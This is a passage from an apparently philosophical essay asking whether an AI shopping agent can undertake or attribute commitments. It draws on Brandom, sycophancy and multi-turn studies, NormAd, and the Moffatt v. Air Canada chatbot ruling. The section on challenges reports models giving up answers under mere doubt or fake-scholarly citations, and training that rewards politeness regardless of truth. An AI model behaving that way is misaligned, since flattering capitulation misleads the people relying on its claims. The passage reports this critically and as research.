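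This is punishment in the thin sense that psychologists of learning use, a response that makes some behaviour less likely. But the formula contains only the raters' preferences. If customers like apologies, the chatbot may learn to apologise for the sweets whether or not they contain gelatine. *The Polite Liar* similarly complains that this kind of training rewards politeness regardless of truth. Most of the training also takes place before Ana uses the agent. If she clicks thumbs-down after her order arrives, that may affect a later model slightly or have no effect. Ana's friends, by contrast, reproached her for a particular sandwich, and she could have told them that it was made of mushrooms.

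Still, Ana can explain to her agent what is wrong, which nobody can do with the thermometer. If she shows it the list of ingredients, it may cancel the sweets and stop buying that brand. A feedback button doesn't turn a thermometer into a speaker, but comparing the agent to a thermometer leaves out its ability to respond to an explanation, which is the ability that matters most for the fourth condition.

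### How models respond to challenges

Ana could challenge the agent's claim that the sweets are vegetarian by asking, "Are you sure?" or by holding the packet up to the camera. If the agent has good grounds for its claim, it should keep to it when she only sounds doubtful, and give it up when she shows it the word "gelatine". An agent that gives in both times is as bad at responding to challenges as one that never gives in.

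In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, and then contradicted their answers. The models switched to the contradicting view in 58.19 per cent of cases. They moved to a right answer in 43.52 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.66 per cent.

The simplest contradictions were the most effective at moving models to right answers, and contradictions that came with a citation were the most effective at moving them to wrong ones. So although most of these changes look like proper withdrawals, the models often gave way without hearing much of a reason, and they also gave way to bad reasons that looked scholarly. The second failing is easier to forgive, since a person told that a medical journal disagrees with him may well back down too. These models date from 2024, so the percentages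 are a poor guide to what a current system would do, but the distinction between good and bad changes of mind is still the right one to test.

A model can also commit itself more strongly than it should. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) draws on Brandom's idea that the strength of a claim should match the speaker's entitlement to it. The paper compares 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rhetorical devices exceeded signs of evidence by a wider margin in the models' texts than in either group of human texts, with a standardised difference of 0.68. Phrases that only perform hesitation, such as remarks about an issue's complexity, appeared about twice as often in the models' texts as in the human ones.

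Part of that result may come from the instructions, which required the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human authors had written whatever they liked for magazines and websites. The study also measures style, not whether the claims were true or whether a model would stand by them. It does suggest that Ana shouldn't judge how thoroughly her agent has checked the ingredients by how carefully it words its reply.

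To track commitments, an agent has to remember what people have said and work out what follows. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either in one message or in pieces over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent across six kinds of task when the instructions came in pieces. Models tended to guess early at details they hadn't yet been given, and then to rely on those guesses. People often give instructions this way. Ana might ask for party food on Monday, mention a nut allergy on Tuesday and say on Wednesday that everything must be vegetarian.

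That experiment concerns one person's requirements, while a scorekeeper also has to keep different people's commitments apart. The dinner with the sweets would test this more directly. Researchers could give a model the conversation and ask what Ana, Ben and Carla each accept about the norm and the ingredients. They could then add a message in which Carla produces a packet that lists pectin, and everyone believes her. The model should now record that Ana may eat the sweets, without changing the norm it attributes to her or recording Ben as a vegetarian.

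### Whether the agent can attribute a commitment to Ana

A chatbot may decline to say whether eating meat is wrong and still tell the host that Ana must not eat the stew. Like Ben, it then appears to attribute a commitment that it doesn't share.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how well models apply norms that they don't apply by default. Models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judged whether what the characters did was socially acceptable there. Even when told the relevant norm, the best models were right less than 82 per cent of the time, compared with more than 95 per cent for people. The study didn't test which norms the models endorse. But etiquette differs between countries, so to be right about some of them, a model has to set aside the verdict it would give if no country were named. Models can evidently do this much of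 the time, though less reliably than people.

Someone can say what a norm requires without attributing a commitment to anyone. Ben, for example, could work out what the rules for a priest of Jupiter would require of him. The shopping agent comes closer to attributing a commitment, because it treats the rule against meat as Ana's. It refuses to put beef in her basket because she has told it that she gave up meat, but it orders steak for Ben the same afternoon, and it would stop refusing if Ana gave up her vow. It can do this without being a vegetarian, and it is hard to see what being one would involve for something that doesn't eat.

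But Ben also commits himself to what he says about Ana, and has to defend it or take it back. If an AI system can't undertake any commitments, as Fenoglio holds, it can't commit itself to what it says about Ana. It can store an accurate record of what she has vowed, like the caterer's program that prints a warning beside her name, and people can use the record to attribute commitments to her. On Fenoglio's view, the system itself doesn't attribute any. So an AI system doesn't need to share Ana's commitment to attribute it to her, but it may need to be able to have some commitment of its own, if only to what it says about her.

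### Who answers for the sweets

A Canadian tribunal has had to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could book a flight and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

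In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

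The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It didn't enforce a promise by the chatbot or the airline, though the effect was much as if the company had made one.

This fits *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025), which draws on Brandom to argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The case also suggests a small correction, because Air Canada didn't accept responsibility. The tribunal imposed it, and Moffatt had been reasonable to rely on the chatbot before anyone had accepted responsibility. The requirement seems to be that others can make somebody answer for the assertions.

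Air Canada isn't a human being either, and it has no brain or feelings. People can still hold it to its word because it has money to lose, staff who answer letters, and a legal identity that lasts from one year to the next. Fenoglio can reply that a company consists of people, who keep score on its behalf. Even so, the example makes it harder to argue that a chatbot can't have commitments merely because it isn't a person, though the chatbot on the website, unlike the airline, had no way to pay Moffatt back.

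Ana's case is similar to Moffatt's. If the company advertised its agent as safe for vegetarians, she should ask it for her money back. If she had read a warning that the agent couldn't check ingredients, and then told her vegetarian guests that everything on the table was fine, they could reasonably complain to her. Either way, the commitment is at present best described as only Ana's or the company's, even if the agent checks ingredients well and argues intelligently about gelatine.

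Different arrangements might change that. An agent could keep one identity and one memory for years, hold a deposit from which it has to compensate customers, and be able to contest complaints it thinks unfair. If the deposit didn't affect how the agent behaved, it would only be the company's insurance. But if the agent took more care because of what it could lose, told Ana why it had bought the sweets, and paid for them when it couldn't defend the purchase, she would have much better grounds for saying that it had broken its word.
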